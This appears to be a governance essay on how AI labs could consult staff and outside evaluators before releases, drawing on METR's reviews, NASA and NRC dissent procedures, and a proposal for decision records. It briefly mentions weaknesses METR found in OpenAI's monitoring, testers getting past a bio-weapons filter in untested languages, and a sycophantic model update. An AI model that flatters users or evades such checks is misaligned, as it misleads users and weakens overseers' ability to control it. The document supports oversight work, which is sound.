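Since the pledges, METR has had better access to Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a lot of other unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

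A pilot exercise by METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI has since published its procedures for on-site assessors, but after the dispute over the three researchers it fired, employees may still be unsure what they can tell an outsider.

Critics doubt that such access is much of a check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Amodei compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, although a bank has no power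 to remove its supervisors.

METR's findings suggest that Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement no check at all. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have criticised its monitoring or suggested that the company had missed a warning threshold. The stronger criticism is that outside evaluators lack authority. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, they can warn a company or publish their concerns, but they can't stop it.

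Events probably influenced the pledges more than anyone's advice did. The pledges came about two months after the Hugging Face incident, while researchers at the leading companies were publicly warning that development was moving too fast. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had a commercial reason to look trustworthy.

We don't yet know whether the new access will change a release. The November review by METR covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so METR's doubt about the warning threshold became public just over sixteen weeks after that date. An evaluator working inside the company could have raised the same doubt in July, when Anthropic was still deciding what its tests meant.

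## How could prior consultation be built into a lab's release review?

Early access is useful only if someone at the lab asks the evaluator for an opinion and has to act on it. Japanese companies ask for opinions through nemawashi, but they developed it among people who stay for decades, rise slowly and deal with the same colleagues every year. AI labs, by contrast, work in secret, release models often and lose staff to rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI.

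### From a Japanese company to an AI lab

Culture is probably not the main obstacle to prior consultation. Pascale found that Japanese subsidiaries adapted to American habits, and American managers already hold many private conversations before meetings. Roberto, in *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer*, reports that in the organisations he studied, the crucial conversations took place one-on-one or in small groups, and formal meetings often ratified choices people had already made. In one case he followed, an executive at an aerospace and defence firm could not say in which month the firm had decided to spend more than $200 million on a shipbuilding facility. By the time the board met to approve the project, everyone knew the decision had been made.

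A lab therefore needs to make sure that the right people take part in the informal conversations its staff already have about a project, and that they do so before the project becomes too hard to stop.

Nemawashi depends more on long employment than on nationality. A sponsor who misreports a colleague's objection at a Japanese company may have to work with that colleague for another twenty years. At a lab, one of them may have left by the next release, so the lab needs a written record of objections rather than relying on what people remember. A Japanese middle manager who has worked in several departments also knows who is likely to object. A lab can't rely on its sponsors knowing this, so it should keep a list of the people to consult for each kind of release.

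Secrecy makes the list harder to use, because a sponsor can't ask a biologist about a model the biologist isn't allowed to know exists. So the lab has to give people access before it needs their opinion. When releases are frequent, nobody can hold a full round of conversations about every small update, but staff who review ten releases a year soon learn whether executives take objections seriously.

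### Would a rival overtake a lab that stops to ask?

A lab that pauses while its competitors continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge, and the world might be no safer. Executives who think their lab is more careful than its rivals can even argue that delay makes the world less safe, because a less careful lab will then have the leading model.

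Competition is a stronger reason to go ahead with a release than to skip consultation. An executive can listen to a tester's objection and still decide that a competitor's progress justifies the risk. The executive should then write down that reason, so that colleagues can later check whether the competitor was about to release a similar model.

A three-week review also doesn't put a lab's research three weeks behind, because other staff can continue training the next model in the meantime. The lab does lose some revenue and feedback from users, which matter. Failing to ask staff can cause delays too. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, partly because of a break-in whose warning signs its staff had seen since May.

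Rosenbacke and colleagues also reply that hospitals and banks may prefer to buy from a lab that can name who checked a model and who could have stopped it, because they have to defend the decisions they make with AI. The first lab to provide those answers would then make sales before its competitors. But the researchers admit that this happens only if customers, insurers and investors ask for this information. Otherwise, the first lab pays for better governance and gets nothing in return.

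The race objection is strongest when the consultation reveals a fault that takes six months to repair. A lab can't remove the pressure to race by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only once a set number of labs have signed up, as some treaties do. Until then, a lab can still ask its testers what is wrong with a model, even if it fears that waiting for repairs would put it behind its competitors.

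### Captured staff and leaked plans

A tester who has spent ten weeks improving a filter with the product team will probably want the product to launch, especially if the tester owns shares in the company. Early consultation can make this worse because it brings the tester into the team sooner.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead. They also want outside supervisors to be paid from a pooled fund, and their test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". But they accept that supervisors will depend on the lab for information, and that many qualified people have worked for a lab or will later. A lab can reduce the problem by including at least one reviewer who took no part in the earlier conversations.

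Consulting more people makes a leak more likely. If a sponsor tells 20 more people about a secret model, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. With 60 more people, it is 26%. The 0.5% is invented, but the added risk is a reason to choose people for what they know and to show each of them only what they need. Most safety testers already know about the model, so asking their opinion adds little risk. It may even reduce the risk if staff who get a proper answer are less likely to take their complaint to a journalist.

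The written record is sensitive because a description of a weak safeguard would help an attacker. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing only that a record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names.

### Releases that nobody can take back

How much consultation a release needs depends largely on whether the lab can withdraw it. Suppose a fault harms the same number of people every day. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, and the lab finds the fault after a week and restores the old version a day later, the harm lasts 8 days. If the lab has published the weights, people may keep using the faulty model for two years, or about 730 days. A conversation that catches the fault before release would then prevent roughly 90 times as much harm as it would if the model ran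 on the lab's servers.

A short review followed by a gradual launch may be enough for a small update to a hosted model. For open weights, the lab has to finish its consultation before release, because even a gradual launch doesn't let it take the weights back. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the image of a lock with two keys to irreversible decisions, so that no executive can make one alone. They point out that once the weights are public there is no company for a supervisor to work inside, and they leave it to developers of open models to explain what an independent challenge would look like.

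### A veto, or a right to be answered?

Before a rocket launch, the controller at each station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. This veto works well because each controller answers a narrow question and the hold may last only minutes. A release decision is broader. If every safety specialist could block a model for any reason, a lab might face the delays that the NHS teams complained about, and sponsors would have more reason to withhold information from the specialists. A veto tied to a specific test result is more practical.

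NASA gives some of its specialists more than an advisory role but less than a veto. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 after managers decided not to act on a foam strike, and NASA later formalised how staff can dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges that before some past accidents, people had technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard.

Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff at NASA have their own chains of command, called technical authorities, separate from the managers who run a project. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project must follow a technical authority's direction about that authority's own requirements. Managers who disagree can ask for a higher-level review. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that a dispute between the two sides moves up both chains one level at a time.

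Anyone on a team can also dissent. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, people can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and formally dissent. They have a duty to raise their views in time. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement important enough to need a timely decision by higher management. A dissent can go as high as NASA's Administrator.

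In a lab, the middle choice lets a tester who would have preferred another week of tests say so in writing without starting a formal dispute, and it shows the executive that agreement was not complete. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* also reports that writing a dispute down made it less personal and helped people understand each other better, so they often settled it before it reached senior managers.

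This is NASA's own description of its procedure, and it doesn't include how many decisions changed. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the drug regulator's evaluation centre had no measures, apart from surveys, of how well their dissent procedures worked.

### Two ways to object at the nuclear regulator

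The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published more about its procedures, which separate early objections from late ones. An employee who worked on or reviewed a draft document can file a *non-concurrence* before managers sign it. If the agency has already settled its position, the employee can instead file a *differing professional opinion*, which a panel examines.

Early on, the non-concurrence procedure had an obvious flaw, because the manager responsible for a draft was the first to judge an objection to it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) describes how that manager wrote the agency's reply to the objection, and another manager then signed the document. Staff also disagreed about the procedure's purpose. Some objectors thought it succeeded if management considered their view, while some of the managers who signed the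 documents thought it succeeded if anyone had raised a view.

The NRC (2020) later adopted rules that give the final decision to an approver further removed from the draft, a senior manager above the person who signs the document. A coordinator also emails the objection to everyone reviewing the draft, and the approver must sign off on the objection before the agency issues the document. A lab could copy this arrangement almost unchanged.

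The older panels had similar problems with independence. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), a former employee complained that one panel member had to check his own calculations. One office director took seven months to pass on a decision that should normally take seven days, and one case had been open for about nine years. Only 9 of the 27 users interviewed believed that the agency had directly addressed their issue, though 18 said they would use the procedure again.

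### How often did an objection change the decision?

NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) comes closest to an answer. A review panel read all 47 objections that staff had filed since 1994 and recommended awards for two people whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". That is about 4%, but it is a minimum, because the panel was looking for people who deserved recognition and hadn't received it, and it didn't report how many other objections had changed something.

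Objectors gave a more favourable account in a later survey. The NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. Twelve of the filers still worked there, and nine of them answered the survey. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. People who had left, perhaps because of how the agency treated them, were not in the survey.

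Those who objected before the decision were less happy. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), only 32% of people surveyed about their own non-concurrences said managers had fully considered their views before deciding. It also reports that 75% had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. These three figures match six, five and two people out of eight, so they may cover only a small group who said they had suffered for objecting. The 2010 audit had found three objectors whose scores fell in their next performance review, but nothing in the reviews linked the drop to their objections.

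Fear can silence people even if retaliation is rare. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2018) cites a 2015 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff. Only 64% thought people there could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. Lochbaum was a critic of the agency, but the figure came from its own internal study.

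Harrison calls an objection "viable" if, under the right conditions, it would substantially change a decision or the basis for it. A viable objection improves a decision only if the person who has it raises it and the reviewers then reach an appropriate conclusion. An agency can fail at either stage, and a count of objections doesn't show which. The count may rise because staff trust the procedure more or because managers have stopped listening to them informally. Apart from timing, the agency's tracking systems held no data that could confirm or refute the complaints Harrison collected.

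The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a good reason, but it concerns fairness more than the quality of decisions. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog's review of dissent channels across the US government, found few public cases where using one had led to change.

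The agency's recent changes suggest that reviewing dissent need not take long. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, among thousands of decisions. A non-concurrence used to take 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. Two trials of the faster procedure took 7.5 days on average. The agency has also cut its target for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21.

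Much of the time saved comes from letting reviewers set aside their other work and from ranking objections by their importance to safety. The ranking could go wrong, because somebody has to judge an objection's importance before anyone has studied it. The agency insists the reviews are as thorough as before, but two trials are too few to confirm that.

### What "Who Can Say No?" adds

The nuclear regulator's procedures begin when an employee objects. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that labs keep a record of every consequential decision, whether or not anyone objects. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal.

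Each decision would have a named owner, whom people could later ask to explain it. Before anyone acted on the decision, the lab would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the lab could still stop or reverse the decision. Someone would later add what happened. The record would cover the release and also earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, since these can make a release almost inevitable.

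If the owner overrides a warning, the owner's name and written reason go on the record. A later review would judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and refrained from retaliating against the critic. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would pass. This protects executives from blame for bad luck and gives them less reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a badly designed review to one that rewards a surgeon for keeping the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

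They also warn about records that look complete but are misleading. If staff log a challenge after the decision, the file shows only that somebody listened, not that the objection could have changed the outcome. Suppose an executive approves a launch on Monday, and on Thursday an assistant asks the testers for their concerns and adds them to the file. An auditor who reads it a year later will see a list of objections above a signature and may conclude that the executive considered them before signing. Timestamps that nobody at the lab can alter would prevent this.

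For every new generation of models, labs would publish how long the model took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents it had specified in advance. If one model takes 30 weeks to build and 10 to review, and a later one takes 12 weeks to build and 14 to review, the reviewers are falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unanswered questions that pass from one generation to the next "review debt".

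The clocks are only a warning, because the length of a review doesn't reliably show its quality. A lab could also distort the figures, for instance by starting the first clock late and stopping it early. The lab should therefore publish a rule about what reviewers must finish before the next step, as well as the clocks. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to run the clocks eventually, but a lab could start publishing them next week without anyone's permission.

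The researchers collected fifty older practices that resemble their proposals, including quarantine and the football referee. The list shows that many institutions have found it useful to give someone the power to say no, but not that the proposed measures would improve a lab's decisions. The researchers don't claim that their theories prove this either.

### A twelve-week release

This example combines the better parts of these procedures with findings from the experiments on group decisions. Lena sponsors the release of a new hosted model. Omar, a senior executive, makes the final decision. Ines runs the consultation and doesn't report to Lena.

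In week 1, before any test results arrive, the three of them ask ten people under what conditions the lab should release a model like this. They also ask how long tests and repairs will take, and agree on which results would stop the launch. For example, the launch stops if testers get past the filter on biological weapons more than twice in 500 attempts. It also stops if two testers independently report the same odd behaviour, until somebody has tested for it. This second rule gives weight to impressions that people can't yet measure, like those OpenAI overruled before the sycophancy update.

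Testing runs from week 2 through week 5. In week 6 the ten people separately write down what they know, what worries them and whether they would release the model. Nobody sees the other answers until everyone has finished, and Lena and Omar keep their own opinions to themselves.

In week 7 Ines talks to each person alone, since some may mention things they wouldn't put in writing. She checks the wording of those concerns and passes them on without names. The ten then read the whole collection and discuss it with Ines and Omar. The person who tested the filter has written that all the attempts were in English. A sales manager has written that most of the first customers are in Brazil. Neither thought their own point was a reason to stop the launch, but together the two facts suggest an obvious test in Portuguese, which takes three days.

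If the filter passes, Omar answers the remaining objections in writing in week 8. He has to do this himself because Lena would be judging criticism of her own plan. Anyone who still thinks the danger is serious can take the objection to the person one level up, who has to reply within the same week. Omar then decides, and the lab announces a date only after that. It spends weeks 9 to 12 preparing the launch.

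| Step | Week | What it guards against | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question and stopping conditions | 1 | Asking too late; changing the standard after seeing the results | 1 week, or none if the model is still in training |
| Run the tests | 2–5 | Unknown faults | None, because the lab would test anyway |
| Write independent judgments | 6 | People copying each other | 1 week |
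| Talk one-to-one, then together | 7 | A sponsor filtering objections; facts that stay separate | 1 week |
| Answer objections, then decide | 8 | Overruling people without a reason; nobody being responsible | 1 week |
| Announce the date and prepare | 9–12 | Committing to a launch before deciding on it | None, unless the lab would have prepared earlier |

A lab that skipped the extra steps would need eight weeks, four for testing and four for preparation, so the full procedure adds four. Most of the added time is waiting. If ten people each spend four hours writing and an hour with Ines, and then all meet with Ines and Omar for three hours, the total is 40 + 20 + 36 = 96 hours, or twelve working days shared among twelve people. If they set aside other work, as the nuclear regulator's reviewers now do, they could probably fit weeks 6 to 8 into one week. Agreeing on the stopping conditions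 while the model is still in training saves another week. The release then takes nine weeks, one more than it would without the extra steps.

Now suppose the filter fails in Portuguese. Repairs take six weeks and new tests take two, so Omar decides in week 16 and the launch moves to week 20. The lab loses eight weeks of sales, but it hasn't promised anyone a date. Lena could save time by preparing the launch during the review, though each contract she signs would make it harder for Omar to say no.

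The lab can't spend 96 hours on every minor update. Instead, two people outside the product team could give their opinions on the same day, and any safety tester could request the full procedure. Omar could still approve the release at the end, so the request wouldn't be a veto. If an urgent repair makes a model safer, the lab should release it at once and write the record afterwards.

The procedure wouldn't have prevented every failure in the OpenAI cases. Omar may read a sound objection, answer it carefully and still make the wrong choice. A sponsor may also bypass the procedure, as Microsoft did in India with the joint safety board, unless engineers withhold the model until they see a signed record.

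### Testing whether it works

Consultation is a standard part of risk management in other industries, but its use in AI still needs much more research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a long review, omits it to keep the scope manageable. A lab with several product teams could run a useful experiment on consultation without permanently denying it to anyone.

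Twelve teams would start with their usual method. Every three months, three more teams, chosen at random, would switch to the new one, until all twelve had switched after a year. The teams that hadn't yet switched would serve as a comparison, since a new law or a change of chief executive would affect both groups. If each team made two releases per quarter, researchers could compare 60 releases under each method over five quarters.

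The main measure could be the share of decisions that changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative number about control. Each sponsor would file the intended plan before consulting anyone. Assessors who didn't know which method the team had used would then compare the plan with the final decision. They would record whether the lab added a safeguard, restricted access, delayed the launch or cancelled it.

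For this purpose, the nuclear regulator's form would need an extra question about how important the changes were. The boxes on NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, a completed example, show whether the objector finally agreed, still disagreed, or accepted some of the changes but still disagreed. A researcher would need both answers, because an objector can give in when nothing has changed or keep disagreeing after getting most of the changes they wanted.

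Sponsors could manipulate the measure by filing an extravagant plan and then dropping parts they never wanted. A changed decision may also be worse. Independent experts should therefore read each file without knowing how the release turned out, and judge whether the decision-maker used the available information well. Researchers should also record how long each review took, the time spent on repairs, faults found within 90 days of launch, and anonymous answers to the question "Did you know of a problem that you didn't raise?"

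The experiment would be small. If the new method raised the share of changed decisions from 10% to 25%, researchers would need about 100 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have 60, and because releases by the same team tend to resemble each other, they would actually need more than 100. Serious faults are rarer, so detecting a fall from 5% of releases to 2.5% would require about 900 releases in each group, more than a single lab could easily provide. Several labs would have to use the same definitions and pool their results.

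Drills would give an answer sooner. Researchers could prepare a fictional release with a known fault, divide the clues among real testers, engineers and managers, and have some teams use the new procedure and others their usual one. They could then count how many teams find the fault and how long they take. Unlike the students who chose a pilot, the participants would be working with their real colleagues and bosses, but a bad decision would harm nobody.
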